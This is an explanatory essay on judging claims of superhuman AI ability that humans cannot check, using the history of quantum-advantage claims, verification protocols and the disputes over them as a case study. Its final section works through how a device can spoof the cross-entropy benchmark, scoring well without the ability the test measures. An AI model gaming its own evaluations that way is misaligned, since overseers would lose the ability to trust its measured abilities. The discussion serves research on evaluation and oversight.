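# Certifying claims of superhuman AI ability when the answers cannot be checked: lessons from quantum advantage

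## What is being claimed, and why can it not simply be checked?

An AI system is superhuman at a task if it performs that task better than any human can. Some claims of superhuman ability are easy to test. For example, a chess program can play the world champion. Other claims concern tasks where telling a good answer from a bad one requires the same superhuman ability, so a human judge has to decide whether to believe the claim without being able to check the answers.

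Researchers in quantum computing have faced a similar difficulty. A quantum computer stores and processes information in the quantum states of atoms, tiny circuits or light. Its builders want to show quantum advantage, which means doing a defined task faster than any classical (ordinary) computer can. Google announced the first such result in 2019, for a task whose full-size output no classical computer could check at the time. Other groups later announced results of their own.

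The claim has three parts, for an AI or a quantum computer: the machine's answers are right, its rivals (humans for an AI, classical computers for a quantum computer) could not have produced them, and the machine did the work itself. Each part can fail while the others hold. A machine that factors 15 into 3 and 5 is right, but a schoolchild can do the same. No rival will reproduce a page of random digits, but the page doesn't answer any question. The chess automaton that Wolfgang von Kempelen first showed in 1770 played strong chess, but a human player hidden inside it chose the moves.

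The two parts of the claim need different evidence. For the first, the judge needs a way to test the answers without relying on the claimant's word. The second is harder to establish because it covers every method the rival has or might yet find. The best evidence would be a proof that no method would let the rival do the same, but for quantum computers nobody has such a proof for the large speed-ups people hope for. Lanes, Beji and colleagues (2025), in *A framework for quantum advantage*, point out that the known separations depend either on the best classical algorithms found so far or on unproved assumptions. *Experimentally Testable Quantum Advantage in Shallow Circuits* (2026) makes the same point about the best-known experiments, which compare a quantum processor with the strongest classical methods available.

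So the evidence for the second part is mostly a record of failed attempts, and its strength depends on how much effort went into them. *The vast world of quantum advantage* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses "pseudo-advantage" for a quantum lead that lasts only until someone finds an overlooked classical method. One of its examples is a quantum algorithm for recommendation systems (the software that suggests films or products), which seemed exponentially faster than any classical algorithm until researchers found one with comparable performance.

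Evidence for the third part concerns how the answers were produced. It consists of records of the run, control over what went into the machine, and some assurance that no hidden helper or stored copy supplied the result. Lanes and colleagues leave this part out of their definition of quantum advantage, which requires only validated output and a separation from classical methods. That omission is reasonable for a laboratory running its own device, but less so for a judge who sees only the answers.

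### How different tasks can be checked

The difficulty of the first part depends on the task. Factoring is the easiest case because the answer comes with a certificate, which lets a weaker party check it quickly. Finding the prime factors of 8,051 by hand takes some patience, but anyone given 83 and 97 can multiply them in half a minute. For a well-chosen 600-digit number, the multiplication is still trivial for a computer, but no known classical method finds the factors in a reasonable time. Some AI tasks have similarly easy mechanical checks. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists short mathematical answers, executable code and puzzles with explicit constraints. But a certificate doesn't help establish the other two parts of the claim. A claimant who picks the number can multiply two primes in private, publish the product and then "find" the factors, so the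 judge has to pick the number.

No certificate proves that a chess move is good, but players can be compared by playing each other. The judge only has to know the rules and see who wins, and the result itself shows that the rival failed. However, a contest only ranks the players who took part. Some scientific problems work in much the same way. Physicists can estimate a molecule's lowest possible energy with methods that never go below the true value, so the lowest estimate is the best one even though nobody knows the right answer.

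A judge can check a forecast by writing it down, waiting, and comparing it with what happened. This requires many forecasts, since anyone can be lucky once, but the judge does not have to be skilled at forecasting.

Some answers cannot be checked by any of these methods. Random circuit sampling, the task in Google's 2019 experiment, means producing strings of 0s and 1s with the probabilities set by a randomly chosen quantum program. The strings come with no certificate, cannot be tested against an opponent and are not confirmed by any later event. Lanes and colleagues conclude that classical computers cannot feasibly verify the output at scale. In AI, much open-ended work has neither a single right answer nor a rule for recognising a good one. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, evaluators then rely on human preferences, or on a model that has learned to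 predict them.

### Where human grading gives out

For a long time that fallback was good enough, because the humans were better than the machines. David Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, argues that it stops working as a system nears the level of the top humans. His first example is chess. In 1970 the program Mac Hack VI could win some tournaments but was no match for a grandmaster. If researchers had measured progress by having grandmasters grade each program's moves, the method would have worked for decades. It would have begun to fail in the late 1990s, because the moves grandmasters favour are not always the ones that win, and ten years later the grades would have been meaningless. Researchers avoided this problem because chess programs can play each other. Manheim notes that we know from those games that engines took roughly a decade after Deep Blue, the IBM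 machine that beat the world champion in 1997, to become far better than the best humans.

When experts write the answer key, a system that becomes more accurate than they are gets a lower score. Suppose experts label 1,000 medical scans and get 50 of them wrong. A system that copies the experts' labels, including the mistakes, scores 100%, while one that reads every scan correctly scores 95%.

Manheim's medical example is a system that detects a cancer on a scan where no human can see one. The answer key lists the patient as healthy, so the system loses a point. A year later, doctors may be able to diagnose the cancer, which would show that the system was right. But someone has to keep the records and go back to look, and Manheim doubts that anyone will look.

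He considers treatment a worse case. If a system prescribes a drug that doctors believe is wrong for the patient, they will refuse to give it, so he thinks there would be no way to tell that it was the better choice. This seems too strong, because a trial that assigned some patients to the system's prescriptions and others to the doctors' would show which were better, even if no one understood the system's choices. However, few doctors or ethics boards would approve a treatment that looks like a mistake. The argument is stronger for advice that people can follow only once, such as a plan for a country's economy, because there is no second group to compare.

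Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension*, turn the worry into a definition. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with an answer key, and they use "post-comprehension regime" for the situation in which benchmarks of the present kind can no longer measure significant improvement in the best language models. One or more of four conditions then hold:

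- Humans cannot reliably write questions at the frontier of what models can do.
- No trustworthy answer key exists: even if a model proposes a reference answer, humans cannot verify it.
- Humans cannot feasibly evaluate an answer as a whole.
- Labels of difficulty lose their meaning, because humans cannot tell a hard question from an ambiguous or ill-posed one.

On the first condition, they observe that a useful question must be too hard for current models, have a definite answer and take a person only reasonable effort to write. Research mathematicians reportedly needed months to produce a few hundred such problems for the FrontierMath benchmark. On the fourth condition, a problem may look hard because it needs a new idea, because its wording leaves something out, or because it is impossible, and telling which is the case nearly amounts to solving it. The usual statistical methods do not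 help much because they infer difficulty from how many test-takers solve a problem, and *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) notes that they cannot predict the difficulty of one that has not been solved yet.

Marro and colleagues expect software to help with the checking but not to remove the problem. They doubt that formal proof, in which a program such as Lean checks every step of an argument, is a general solution, for three reasons: many tasks are hard to formalise, the formal statement may not capture what people meant, and if an AI writes a formal proof too long to read, people are back to trusting the AI. The first two reasons are sound, but the third is not, because the checker accepts or rejects a proof by fixed rules, whoever wrote it and however long it is. People still have to read the statement that the machine proved, but it is usually far shorter than the proof.

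The definition is also rather loose, since meeting one of the four conditions is enough. A shortage of good questions is inconvenient but harmless where certificates exist, because anyone can make a hard factoring problem by multiplying two large primes. The second and third conditions are the serious ones. As a remedy, Marro and colleagues propose critique-resilient benchmarking, in which rival models look for errors small enough for a human to confirm.

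### Qubits, circuits and samples

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, its quantum counterpart, can also be in a superposition, a mix of the two. According to NIST's *Quantum Computing Explained*, each additional qubit doubles the number of combinations the mix can contain. Google's 2019 machine had 53 qubits, which allow about nine quadrillion combinations, each a string of 0s and 1s. The machine's state assigns each string *x* a number called its amplitude, *a*(*x*).

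An experimenter cannot read the amplitudes directly, because measuring the qubits destroys the superposition and returns a single random string, with probability |*a*(*x*)|² of getting *x*. Each measurement is therefore one sample from a probability distribution. To learn more about the distribution, the experimenter has to prepare the state again and take another sample.

A quantum circuit is the program a quantum computer runs. The textbook *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation* (2025) sets out the standard picture, in which wires represent qubits and gates represent operations on them. The qubits typically start at 0, the gates change the amplitudes, and a measurement ends the run. One common gate takes a qubit from 0 to an equal mix of 0 and 1, so measuring it gives each result half the time. If the same gate is applied again before measuring, the result is always 0, because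 the two contributions to the amplitude of 1 have opposite signs and cancel. Coin flips do not cancel in this way, and cancellation on a huge scale is a large part of what makes quantum circuits hard to simulate on a classical computer.

Because the task is sampling, it is also impossible to tell whether the output is right just by looking at it. You can test whether a die is loaded by rolling it a few hundred times and counting how often each face comes up. But a 53-qubit circuit has about nine quadrillion possible outputs, and if their probabilities are reasonably even, a million samples are unlikely to include the same output twice, so counting doesn't work. *A Cryptographic Perspective on the Verifiability of Quantum Advantage* (2023) cites a proof that for distributions spread out in this way, certifying that samples come from something close to the right distribution takes exponentially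 many samples.

Noise makes checking even harder. NIST puts the error rate of the best quantum computers at roughly one in every thousand operations, against one in a quintillion for classical machines. If errors strike independently at that rate, a circuit of 1,000 operations runs without an error about 37% of the time, and a circuit of 5,000 less than 1% of the time. As *What is my quantum computer good for?* (2024) explains, a real device therefore draws its strings from a different distribution than its circuit specifies. The honest claim is that the samples partly follow the specified distribution, which is harder to check than a claim that they follow it exactly.

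### Provers and verifiers

Computer scientists call the party making a claim the prover and the party deciding whether to believe it the verifier. The prover is the stronger of the two and may be dishonest. A test has completeness if an honest prover with a true claim passes, and soundness if a false claim fails with high probability.

Suppose a colour-blind verifier holds two balls that look identical to her, and a prover says that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, brings them out and asks whether they changed places. A prover who sees the colours gets this right every time, which is completeness. If the balls are in fact the same colour, the prover can only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times running is 1 in 2²⁰, about one in a million. That is soundness. The verifier ends up with excellent evidence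 for a difference she still cannot see. (A scratch on one ball would ruin the test, since a prover could then pass with two red ones.)

Soundness can be statistical or, more weakly, computational. The example has statistical soundness, because no amount of computing power helps a cheating prover guess a hidden coin toss. Many protocols for quantum computers have only computational soundness, which holds against provers that cannot solve some problem believed to be too hard for them. Tests also differ in which claim they are sound for. Multiplying the factors back together shows whether the answer is right, but not what kind of machine found it. Other tests aim to show that the prover is a quantum computer.

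Verifiers also differ in what they may assume. With a trusted experimenter, as is usual in physics, the verifier believes that the reported measurements were made as described and asks only what they show. This assumes the third part of a claim, that the machine did the work. With an untrusted server, the verifier sends questions, sees only the answers and assumes nothing about how they were produced. A customer who rents an AI over the internet is in this position. *Theoretical and Experimental Perspectives of Quantum Verification* (2021) describes protocols for this setting, in which a user with limited computing power checks the output of a powerful quantum device.

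### Why quantum advantage is a fair test case

Random circuit sampling has a strong machine and a weaker judge that cannot check the machine's answers. It is a cleaner case than most of AI because only two of the four conditions in the post-comprehension regime hold in full, the ones about missing answer keys and unreadable answers. The other two do not, because a classical computer can draw a new random circuit in an instant, and the difficulty grows in a roughly understood way with the number of qubits and gates. The problems with these claims were therefore not caused by a shortage of good questions.

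The quantum case is also attractive because the argument took place in public. Lanes and colleagues want every claim of quantum advantage treated as a falsifiable hypothesis that others try to break. They also consider several existing claims unsubstantiated, though most of these researchers work at IBM, which competes with the companies behind some of those claims. IBM's *Quantum Advantage Tracker* describes an open website where researchers post quantum results and classical attempts to match them. The site received 30 submissions within months of its launch. Its list, *Advantage trackers*, sorts entries by how people can check them, with one category for problems that have known answers or easily checked witnesses.

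Such a claim can be overturned within months. In October 2025 the start-up BlueQubit reported that a quantum computer had solved a sampling problem in about two hours, and extrapolated that its classical method would need 3.2 million years. By February 2026 new classical methods were solving BlueQubit's problems in anywhere from a few seconds to an hour. The problems had a known answer built in, so the quantum computer's result was never in doubt, and only the claim about classical computers failed. IBM's account of the defeat is easy to believe because the company sells quantum computers and had been running the same kind of problem on its own hardware.

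Physicists do not agree on whether anyone has achieved quantum advantage, even with a public record. In *Has quantum advantage been achieved?* (Quantum Frontiers, January 2026), the physicist Dominik Hangleiter recalls asking that question at two talks, where most of the audience were physicists. He expected nearly everyone to say yes, but fewer than half did each time. He got the impression that many had dismissed Google's 2019 claim once a classical simulation appeared, and had not kept up with the experiments and theory since.

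## What became of the quantum advantage claims?

Many of those physicists had written off Google's claim about a chip called Sycamore. On 23 October 2019 Google announced that Sycamore had run a random circuit with 53 qubits and 20 layers of gates, and that it had drawn a million strings in 200 seconds. Google put the fidelity at about 0.2%. Fidelity measures how closely the state that a noisy device prepares matches the intended one, with 100% being a perfect match. Google estimated that Summit, then a leading supercomputer, would need 10,000 years for the same job.

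Google measured the 200 seconds but extrapolated the 10,000 years from the best classical algorithms it knew of. The 10,000 years was an estimate of the baseline, meaning the best performance of the rival that a claimant says it beats. *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (LaRose, 2024) traces how other researchers revised that estimate over the next five years.

### From 10,000 years to 86 seconds

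Researchers at IBM made the first challenge two days before the announcement, because a draft had leaked through a NASA server in September. They argued that the Summit supercomputer could do the job in days by storing all 2⁵³ amplitudes and updating them gate by gate. At eight bytes each, the amplitudes take up about 72 petabytes, so the plan used Summit's disks as well as its working memory. Nobody has run it, and LaRose considers IBM's claim unsubstantiated.

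In February 2020 another group lowered the estimated simulation time to 195 days on Summit. Later that month a third team actually simulated circuits with 54 qubits and 20 layers, in under 48 hours on a single processor core and at a fidelity close to Google's. But the team had replaced Google's two-qubit gate with one that is easier to simulate, and it could not reach the same fidelity with a gate as hard as Google's.

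In May 2020, researchers drew three million samples from shallower circuits of 14 layers in 264 seconds, a task Google had predicted would take 1.1 years. They did not run the full 20-layer circuits but estimated that these would take 12 hours if their hardware worked at 100% efficiency. It had managed about 15% in the shallower run, and at that efficiency the 20-layer run would take more than three days.

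In March 2021, two researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences simulated the full-size circuits in five days on 60 graphics processors (GPUs). Their strings came in batches, and the strings within each batch agreed on 32 of the 53 bits, whereas a quantum computer's samples are independent. In November 2021, the same two and a colleague (Pan, Chen and Zhang) produced about a million independent strings at a fidelity of 0.37%, in 15 hours on 512 GPUs. That was still far slower than Sycamore, though they estimated that one of the largest supercomputers could finish in a few dozen seconds.

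Zhao and colleagues reported the decisive run in June 2024. It produced three million samples in 86 seconds on 1,432 GPUs and used about three times as much electricity as Sycamore. Google's estimate of the classical running time had been too high by a factor of more than three billion, although newer hardware accounts for part of that.

None of this work cast doubt on Sycamore's 200-second run. The machine did what Google said it did. Only the claim about how long classical computers would need proved wrong, and refuting it took much longer than people tend to remember. Estimates of the classical running time fell sharply within months, but it took two years for anyone to produce a million independent samples classically, and more than four and a half for anyone to report doing so faster than Sycamore.

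### How the simulation became cheaper

Most of these attacks used tensor networks, which represent each gate in a circuit as a small table of numbers and each wire between gates as an index that two tables share. To find the amplitude of one output string, a classical computer has to add up a contribution from every possible way of putting 0s and 1s on the wires inside the circuit. It doesn't have to list them all, because it can merge two neighbouring tables by summing over the wires they share, and repeat this until one number remains. Physicists call this contracting the network.

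The amount of computation depends heavily on the order of the merges. Suppose *A* and *B* are tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers and *v* is a column of 1,000. Multiplying *A* by *B* and then by *v* takes about a billion multiplications. Multiplying *B* by *v* first, and then *A* by the result, gives the same answer with two million. A circuit like Google's allows a vast number of orders, and much of the progress after 2019 came from programs that search for good ones.

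Researchers also learned to slice the network by fixing a few wires at 0 or 1. Each choice of values leaves a smaller job that a separate processor can do. The March 2021 run consisted of about eight million such jobs, each small enough to fit in the memory of one GPU.

The other large reduction in classical computing time came from Sycamore's noise. A fidelity of 0.2% means, roughly, that two strings in every thousand come from the right distribution and the rest are random. A classical computer can therefore imitate Sycamore by sampling 2,000 of the million strings from the right distribution and choosing the other 998,000 at random. The 195-day estimate already relied on this shortcut.

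Pan, Chen and Zhang used a different method to reduce the computation by accepting lower fidelity. They cut eight wires in the network, keeping only the contributions in which those wires carry a 0. Each cut halves the fidelity, so eight cuts leave 1/256, or 0.39%, which is still higher than the fidelity of Google's machine. Zhao and colleagues divided the problem into about 17 million jobs and did only 0.03% of them. They then selected the strings that looked best, to match Google's score on XEB, the benchmark for these experiments. Matching the score is a little easier than matching the fidelity.

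A more accurate quantum computer would not have offered its imitators this discount, which matters for the claims that came later.

### The later claims

LaRose grades each claim by how much later work has weakened it. A *challenge* greatly reduces the estimated time a classical computer would need, or calls some part of the experiment into question. A *weak refutation* gives evidence that a near-future classical computer could simulate the experiment. A *refutation* means that a classical computer has already simulated it faster than the quantum computer ran it. The table gives these grades, with updates. USTC is the University of Science and Technology of China.

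| Claim | Task | LaRose's grade (2024) | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Sycamore, 2019 | Random circuits, 53 qubits | Refuted | Refuted |
| USTC Jiuzhang, three versions, 2020–2023 | Sampling photons | Weakly refuted | Weakly refuted |
| USTC Zuchongzhi, 2021 | Random circuits, 56 and 60 qubits | Challenged | Challenged |
| Xanadu Borealis, 2022 | Sampling photons | Weakly refuted | Weakly refuted |
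| Google Sycamore, 2023 | Random circuits, 67 and 70 qubits | Unrefuted | Stands |
| IBM, 2023 | Simulating a magnet, 127 qubits | Refuted | Refuted |
| D-Wave, 2024 | Simulating magnets, up to 567 qubits | Unrefuted | Challenged |
| Google Willow, 2024 | Random circuits, 103 qubits | Not graded | Stands, but disputed |
| Quantinuum, 2025 | Random circuits, 56 qubits | Not graded | Stands |
| USTC Zuchongzhi 3.0, 2025 | Random circuits, 83 qubits | Not graded | Stands |

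Jiuzhang and Borealis are photonic machines. They send specially prepared light through a maze of beam splitters and record where the photons come out. USTC estimated that a supercomputer would need 2.5 billion years to imitate the first Jiuzhang, and the Canadian company Xanadu estimated 9 billion for Borealis. In June 2023 Oh and colleagues found a method that takes far less computation. Because these machines lose photons, many of the photons they detect behave like ordinary light, which is easy to simulate. The program separates out that part and does the difficult calculation only for the rest. It generated ten million samples in about an hour. The refutation's only weakness is that the machines were still faster, needing a few minutes or less.

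IBM's claim lasted the shortest time. On 14 June 2023 the company reported that its 127-qubit processor had simulated a model of a magnet, using up to 2,880 two-qubit gates. Its researchers had considered two classical methods and argued that neither could handle a problem of that size. Twelve days later another group used a third method to reproduce the results on a laptop in a few minutes. By September others had cut the time to two or three seconds.

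One of the replies explained that the quantities IBM had measured depended in effect on only about 100 of the 2,880 gates, so a 30-qubit simulation was enough to reproduce the data. The number of qubits and gates had made the problem look much harder than it was.

D-Wave, a Canadian company, builds quantum annealers, special-purpose machines that let a programmable set of magnets evolve under quantum mechanics. In March 2024 it concluded from tests of three classical methods that none could match its largest experiment. LaRose suspected even then that the techniques used against IBM's claim might work here too. Hernández (2026), in *No quantum advantage (yet) in the world of tensor networks*, reports that classical computation is now more accurate than the annealer for some spin glasses, which are magnets with disordered interactions. Because this result covers only some spin glasses, D-Wave's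 claim has been challenged but not refuted.

The larger random-circuit experiments have held up better. Dominik Hangleiter wrote on Quantum Frontiers in January 2026 that, to the best of his knowledge, classical computers had produced samples with the same score only for the 2019 experiment. The techniques that worked at 53 qubits may not be feasible even at 56. For the two 2021 experiments at USTC, other researchers have published estimates of how long a classical simulation would take, ranging from four days on 4,480 GPUs to about five years on a supercomputer, but nobody has reported running one.

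The machines have also become more accurate. In 2019 Google's two-qubit gates failed about 0.6% of the time and its measurements about 4%. Quantinuum's machine, which uses trapped charged atoms as qubits, had error rates of about 0.15% for both. It can also connect any qubit to any other, whereas Google's qubits interact only with their neighbours on a grid.

Google was more careful about the baseline in 2023. It estimated that Frontier, a newer supercomputer, would need 10,000 years to imitate the 67-qubit experiment using all its working memory, but 12 years if it could also use its disks, as IBM had proposed for Summit.

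### Advantages that were never there

In all these cases the quantum computer led for a while, at least over the methods people had tried. Some theoretical leads were mistaken from the start. Huang and colleagues count the recommendation algorithm among these pseudoadvantages, so a baseline can be wrong even when no hardware is involved.

A streaming service has a table with a row for each of its *m* users and a column for each of its *n* films. It knows a few of the entries and wants to predict which other films a user will like. It can do this because people's tastes overlap, so a small number *k* of patterns explains most of the table. In 2016 Kerenidis and Prakash published a quantum algorithm whose running time grows only with *k* and with the logarithm of *mn*. The running times of the classical algorithms known at the time grew as some power of *m* and *n*. With 100 million users and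 10,000 films, *mn* is a trillion, but its natural logarithm is only about 28.

The quantum algorithm needed the data stored in a branching tree that holds running totals of the squared entries. In July 2018 Ewin Tang showed that a classical computer can walk down the branches of the same tree to pick entry *i* of a list *x* with a probability proportional to *x*ᵢ², so it mostly picks large entries. Suppose a list has a million entries, one of them 1,000 and the others 0.1. A program that reads through the list needs about half a million steps on average to find the large entry. One walk down the tree takes about 20 steps and finds it 99% of the time.

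The same trick measures how similar two users' tastes are. If *x* and *y* are lists whose squares each add up to 1, the program picks *i* with probability *x*ᵢ² and writes down *y*ᵢ/*x*ᵢ. The average of many such numbers approaches

Σ *x*ᵢ² · (*y*ᵢ/*x*ᵢ) = Σ *x*ᵢ*y*ᵢ,

which is the standard measure of how well the lists line up. The variance is never more than 1, so the number of draws depends on the precision you want and not on the length of the lists.

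Tang built a complete recommendation algorithm from steps like these, and its running time also grows only with *k* and the logarithm of *mn*. The exponential gap had arisen because the quantum computer was given well-organised data and the classical algorithms it was compared with were not. Tang's algorithm has large overheads, so some difference may remain in practice, and LaRose thinks the quantum version could still be faster.

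Something similar happened in optimisation. In December 2014 Farhi, Goldstone and Gutmann showed that a quantum algorithm could satisfy more equations in a certain kind of puzzle than the best classical algorithm then known. Less than five months later Barak and colleagues published a classical algorithm that did better than the quantum one. According to LaRose, the quantum result prompted people to look for a better classical algorithm. The best classical result had been low partly because few people had had a reason to improve it.

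A fast classical method for factoring would break much of the encryption that protects online commerce, and cryptographers have looked for one for decades without success. This is good evidence that factoring is hard for classical computers. A few physicists' failure to simulate a circuit they designed last year is much weaker evidence that the circuit is hard to simulate, even if they made a serious effort.

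Huang and colleagues prove that it is hard to predict whether a quantum computer would do better on a given circuit than even a single known classical method, Pauli propagation. This method follows the quantity of interest backwards through the circuit as a sum of simple terms, and drops the terms that become too complicated. It works for most circuits but fails for some. If quantum computers can efficiently solve some problems that classical computers cannot, which most researchers believe, then no efficient classical algorithm can make this prediction for every circuit. A quantum computer can make it by running both methods and comparing the results.

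A classical computer can use Pauli propagation to produce an answer to a yes-or-no problem. If it could also check whether that answer was right, it could reverse any wrong answer and nobody would need the quantum computer.

Huang and colleagues conclude that classical technology cannot reliably distinguish genuine advantages from pseudoadvantages. This is slightly too strong, because their theorem does not rule out settling the matter for a particular circuit. But there is no general test, and the theorem covers only one rival method, so predicting a lead over every method is harder still. In most cases a judge can only wait and see whether anyone catches up.

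### The dispute of 2026

Amit Hagar, a philosopher of physics at Indiana University, thinks the record so far should count heavily against the claims that still stand. In *The NISQ Trap* (2026), he argues that every flagship demonstration on noisy intermediate-scale quantum (NISQ) machines, which lack full error correction, has failed within eighteen months, except for Quantum Echoes, an experiment Google published in 2025. In each of the other cases, he says, someone reproduced the result classically, the demonstration turned out to rest on structure that classical methods can handle, or a theorem showed that experiments of its kind can be simulated.

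Hagar attributes this to noise, which restricts present machines to circuits that are short or have a lot of mathematical structure. Those are the circuits that classical methods handle best. He cites a theorem showing that, above a certain noise rate, errors wipe out the effect of all but the last few layers of a circuit. He also points to recent IBM experiments on a one-dimensional chain of magnets. The structure that let noisy hardware run these experiments also makes the chain easy to simulate, and physicists have had an exact solution of the model since 1931. On this view, the only solution is fault tolerance, which means correcting errors faster than they build up.

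This explanation fits IBM's 2023 experiment and the photonic machines well, but Hagar's count is less convincing. By LaRose's dates, the first weak refutation took two years for Google's 2019 claim and two and a half for the first Jiuzhang. Hagar's eighteen-month figure holds only if lesser results are included, such as the correlated strings of March 2021. He also counts Google's 103-qubit Willow experiment as closed by a theorem, although he acknowledges that nobody has reproduced its samples.

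The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied within about a week in *NISQ and quantum supremacy did not fail*. He argues that the random-circuit experiments moved beyond the reach of existing classical computers about two years earlier, unless someone finds a breakthrough algorithm. He considers deep circuits of around 100 qubits hopeless to simulate with any current method, and Quantinuum's circuits especially so because they are no longer very noisy. He also objected that the algorithm behind the theorem on random circuits takes time exponential in the number of layers.

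Hagar answered in the comments that this was only an intermediate result. The main theorem gives a running time that does not depend on the number of layers, because noise makes a long circuit behave like a short one. He conceded that the theorem rests on an assumption about how quickly correlations fade, which has numerical support but no proof. He also conceded that it describes how the running time grows for ever larger circuits, not the running time for a particular experiment. Aaronson replied that noise does eventually make such circuits easy to simulate, but that the machines still produce a measurable signal and so have not reached that point. Hagar said that a signal is not enough to show this, and that at this size the signal is itself an extrapolation.

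Aaronson has the better case on whether classical computers can match these experiments today. A theorem about the limit of very large circuits does not show that a classical computer can produce samples at 103 qubits, and no one has done so. But he agrees with Hagar that without error correction, noise eliminates the advantage beyond some circuit size. The experiments use circuits that are too large to simulate directly but not so large that noise makes them easy to simulate.

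The two also agree on the main weakness of these experiments. Aaronson writes that checking the samples directly seems as hard for a classical computer as faking them. Hagar argues in *The Quantum Advantage Bind* that if a classical computer can check a result, it can also match it, so a result that no classical computer can match goes unchecked.

As a description of random circuit sampling, this is about right. Hagar says, however, that it applies to every demonstration so far, and BlueQubit's experiment is a counterexample, because the built-in answer let the company check the quantum computer's result months before anyone solved the problem classically. (Hagar does make an exception for factoring.)

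Hangleiter's informal polls bear on this dispute but do not settle it. If he is right that many of the doubters had not followed the newer experiments, the first claim's failure made experts more sceptical of later claims they had not examined. Some doubters also questioned the idea of quantum advantage itself, and more experiments of the same kind would not remove that doubt.

### A public record of attempts

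The Quantum Advantage Tracker is a useful site because it collects attempts to beat baselines, and a baseline is only as good as those attempts. PostQuantum reports that IBM, the start-ups Algorithmiq and BlueQubit, and the Flatiron Institute, a research centre in New York, launched it in November 2025. It builds on the kind of openness that LaRose credits for much of the progress against Google's 2019 claim. Google had published its circuits and samples, which gave everyone the same target.

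Quantum Advantage Tracker's *Submit your quantum advantage candidate* requires anyone who proposes a new problem to supply the files that define it, along with the hardware and running times behind any result. Reviewers discuss the entry in public and can ask for a comparison with another classical method. An accepted claim is an "active candidate", which means only that it currently seems to challenge the best classical methods. If a classical method catches up, the entry becomes "superseded".

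One of the listed problems is a circuit of the same type as BlueQubit's, with a built-in answer. On the Quantum Advantage Tracker, IBM reports solving it with 633 seconds on a quantum processor and 197 seconds of classical processing. BlueQubit's classical method took 2,400 seconds on a single GPU, so the quantum computer was ahead until IBM entered its own classical method, which took 38 seconds and was about 22 times faster than its quantum result.

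The episode also shows how little even an expert can tell from a claimant's own efforts. Before anyone had simulated BlueQubit's original circuits, Aaronson wrote that he was satisfied the company had tried hard to find the hidden answer classically and had failed. He noted that it had used at least three techniques to hide the answer, which suggested that it did not fully trust any one of them. He said others should now try, and by February 2026 they had succeeded.

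The Quantum Advantage Tracker cannot make anyone try to refute a claim, so a candidate labelled active may have survived a dozen serious attacks or none. Entries also don't always meet the site's own standards. Those for one class of problems are supposed to have mathematically provable error bars, yet one from IBM and its partners gives a value of 0.649 and "N/A" for both bounds. The organisers also have a stake in the outcome. In Algorithmiq's press release for the launch, IBM's director of research predicted that rigorous verification would confirm quantum advantage by the end of 2026. IBM declared in July that it had reached that goal, based on three new experiments that the site still lists as active candidates.

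The larger gap is that the site has no category for the random-circuit experiments on which Aaronson and Hangleiter base their case. It accepts only estimates of a physical quantity with error bars, searches for the lowest energy of a system, and problems whose answers a classical computer can check. IBM says that without verification, random-circuit experiments cannot count as valid examples of quantum advantage, however hard they are to simulate.

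## How can a machine pass the test without having the ability?

The random-circuit experiments that the Quantum Advantage Tracker leaves out do have a test of their own. The experimenters take the strings that the machine returned and work out how likely each one would be if the circuit ran perfectly. They then average these ideal probabilities. For a circuit of *n* qubits, the linear cross-entropy benchmark (XEB) is

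XEB = 2ⁿ × (average ideal probability of the returned strings) − 1.

A machine that runs the circuit returns likely strings more often than unlikely ones, which raises the average probability of the strings it returns. Random guessing gives an average of 1/2ⁿ and a score of 0.

Suppose a two-qubit circuit should produce 00 with probability 0.5, 01 with 0.3, 10 with 0.15 and 11 with 0.05. The test averages these probabilities over the outputs a device returns, and the score is four times that average, minus 1. Uniform guessing averages 0.25 and scores 0. An honest device, which returns each output with the right probability, averages 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.365 and scores 0.46. A cheat who returns 00 every time averages 0.5 and scores 1.0, more than twice the honest device's score, even though the output looks nothing like the right distribution. Passing a test of an ability without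 having the ability is called spoofing.

The same thing is possible in principle at full size. In a deep random circuit, a string's ideal probability multiplied by 2ⁿ, called *x* here, follows the exponential distribution e⁻ˣ. An ideal device draws each string in proportion to its probability, so the average *x* of its strings is ∫ *x* · *x* e⁻ˣ d*x* = 2, and it scores 2 − 1 = 1. A cheat who returned the million likeliest strings of a 53-qubit circuit would score about 23. The test depends entirely on how hard those strings are to find, since there are nine quadrillion candidates and calculating the probability of even one takes a great deal of computation.

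The random strings in a noisy machine's output add nothing to the score, so its XEB roughly equals its fidelity. That is why Google could read a score of about 0.002 as a fidelity of 0.2%. (For the largest circuits nobody can compute the ideal probabilities, and the teams estimate the score by extrapolation.)

*Limitations of Linear Cross-Entropy as a Measure for Quantum Advantage* (Gao, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2021) points out that XEB serves two purposes. It is a proxy for fidelity, which nobody can measure directly. It is also meant to certify quantum advantage, on the grounds that no classical computer could get such a high score. A proxy only has to work for machines designed to run the circuit, but a certificate has to hold up against every classical program anyone might write, including programs that aren't designed to run it.

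### Why cheating looked hard

*On the Classical Hardness of Spoofing Linear Cross-Entropy Benchmarking* (Aaronson and Gunn, 2019) gave a serious argument that XEB could do the second job. It showed that anyone who can spoof the score can also estimate a random circuit's output probabilities slightly better than by blind guessing.

To estimate the probability that a circuit outputs the string of all 0s, you can pick a random string *z* and add a NOT gate, which swaps 0 and 1, at the end of the circuit on every qubit where *z* has a 1. In the new circuit, *z* has exactly the probability that the all-0s string had in the original. You then give the new circuit to the spoofer, which returns *k* different strings whose average ideal probability is *b*/2ⁿ, with *b* greater than 1. The new circuit looks like any other random circuit, so it gives the spoofer no information about *z*. If *z* is on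 the spoofer's list, you estimate the probability as *b*/2ⁿ. Otherwise, you estimate it as 1/2ⁿ, the average over all strings.

The list contains *z* only with probability *k*/2ⁿ. When it does, the estimate's mean squared error falls by at least (*b* − 1)²/4ⁿ on average, so the overall reduction in error is at least *k*(*b* − 1)²/8ⁿ. Aaronson and Gunn assume that no efficient classical algorithm can reduce the error by even about 1/8ⁿ compared with always guessing 1/2ⁿ. If this assumption, which they call XQUATH, is true, no efficient classical algorithm can reliably produce 1/(*b* − 1)² or more strings with a score of *b* − 1. For a score of 0.002, the limit is 250,000 strings, and Google had collected 30 million.

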